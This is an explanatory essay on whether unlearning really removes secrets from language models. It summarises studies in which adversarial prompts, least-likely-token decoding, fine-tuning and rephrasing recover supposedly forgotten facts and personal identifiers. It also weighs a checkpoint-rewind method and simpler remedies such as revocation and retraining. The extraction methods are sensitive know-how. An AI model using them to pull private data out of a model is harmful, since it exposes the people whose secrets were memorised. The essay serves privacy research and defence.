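If a company discovers a secret in its training data only after training, it may try unlearning, which aims to make the finished model forget the secret. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (November 2026) reported that models that pass the standard tests of forgetting can still reveal the information. That report is based on *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) attributes to researchers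 at Microsoft and UMass.

The researchers applied several unlearning methods to a Llama model with three billion parameters, using TOFU, a standard set of invented facts. Some methods scored above 0.91 for forgetting on straightforward questions. The researchers then tried eight groups of adversarial prompts and used a language model to score how much each reply leaked. The attacks succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a model with no unlearning. An attack counted as successful if the leakage score was above 0.2, so many of these may be partial leaks, and recovering part of a fact is easier than recovering every digit of a card number.

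Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used data much more like the secrets that the attacks in this report target. They invented 400 people, each with a postcode, a nine-digit social insurance number, a blood type and a year of birth, trained a model to memorise them all, and then made it unlearn some.

Unlearning by raising the loss makes the model treat the true postcode as exceptionally unlikely, rather than like any other postcode. The researchers therefore had the model choose the least likely letter or digit at each step, which recovered up to 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes with one common unlearning method. When asked normally, the same model mostly wrote nonsense.

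If unlearning leaves the true value last in the ranking, its exposure is 0 bits and it appears safe, but an attacker who reads the ranking from the bottom finds it with the first guess. The attacker needs the model's probabilities to do this, so a service that returns only text is safer from this attack.

Other defences change only the prompt or the decoding method and leave the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who obtains the weights can recover the secret immediately.

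Further training can also bring information back. Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts, and the models regained 88% of their earlier accuracy on other removed facts that could not be inferred from the first group. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, reversed unlearning with a small amount of loosely related data. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested one method on invented facts and found that just changing the language of a question could undo apparent forgetting.

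The University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory* makes a more optimistic claim. Its method, MSA, uses copies of the model saved during training to work out how particular data changed it, then reverses the change. This is a better starting point than raising the loss on a finished model, because a copy saved before the secret first appeared contains no trace of it. But the result would count as removal only if it withstood an attacker who ranks candidates from both ends.

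Unlearning also requires the company to know which secret to remove, and the victim of a poisoning attack may not know that anything has leaked. A company that does know often has simpler options. It can cancel a leaked access key or card number. For a social security number, it can delete every copy from the data and fine-tune again from a clean base model. This is practical with a few thousand examples and leaves nothing of the secret to recover.
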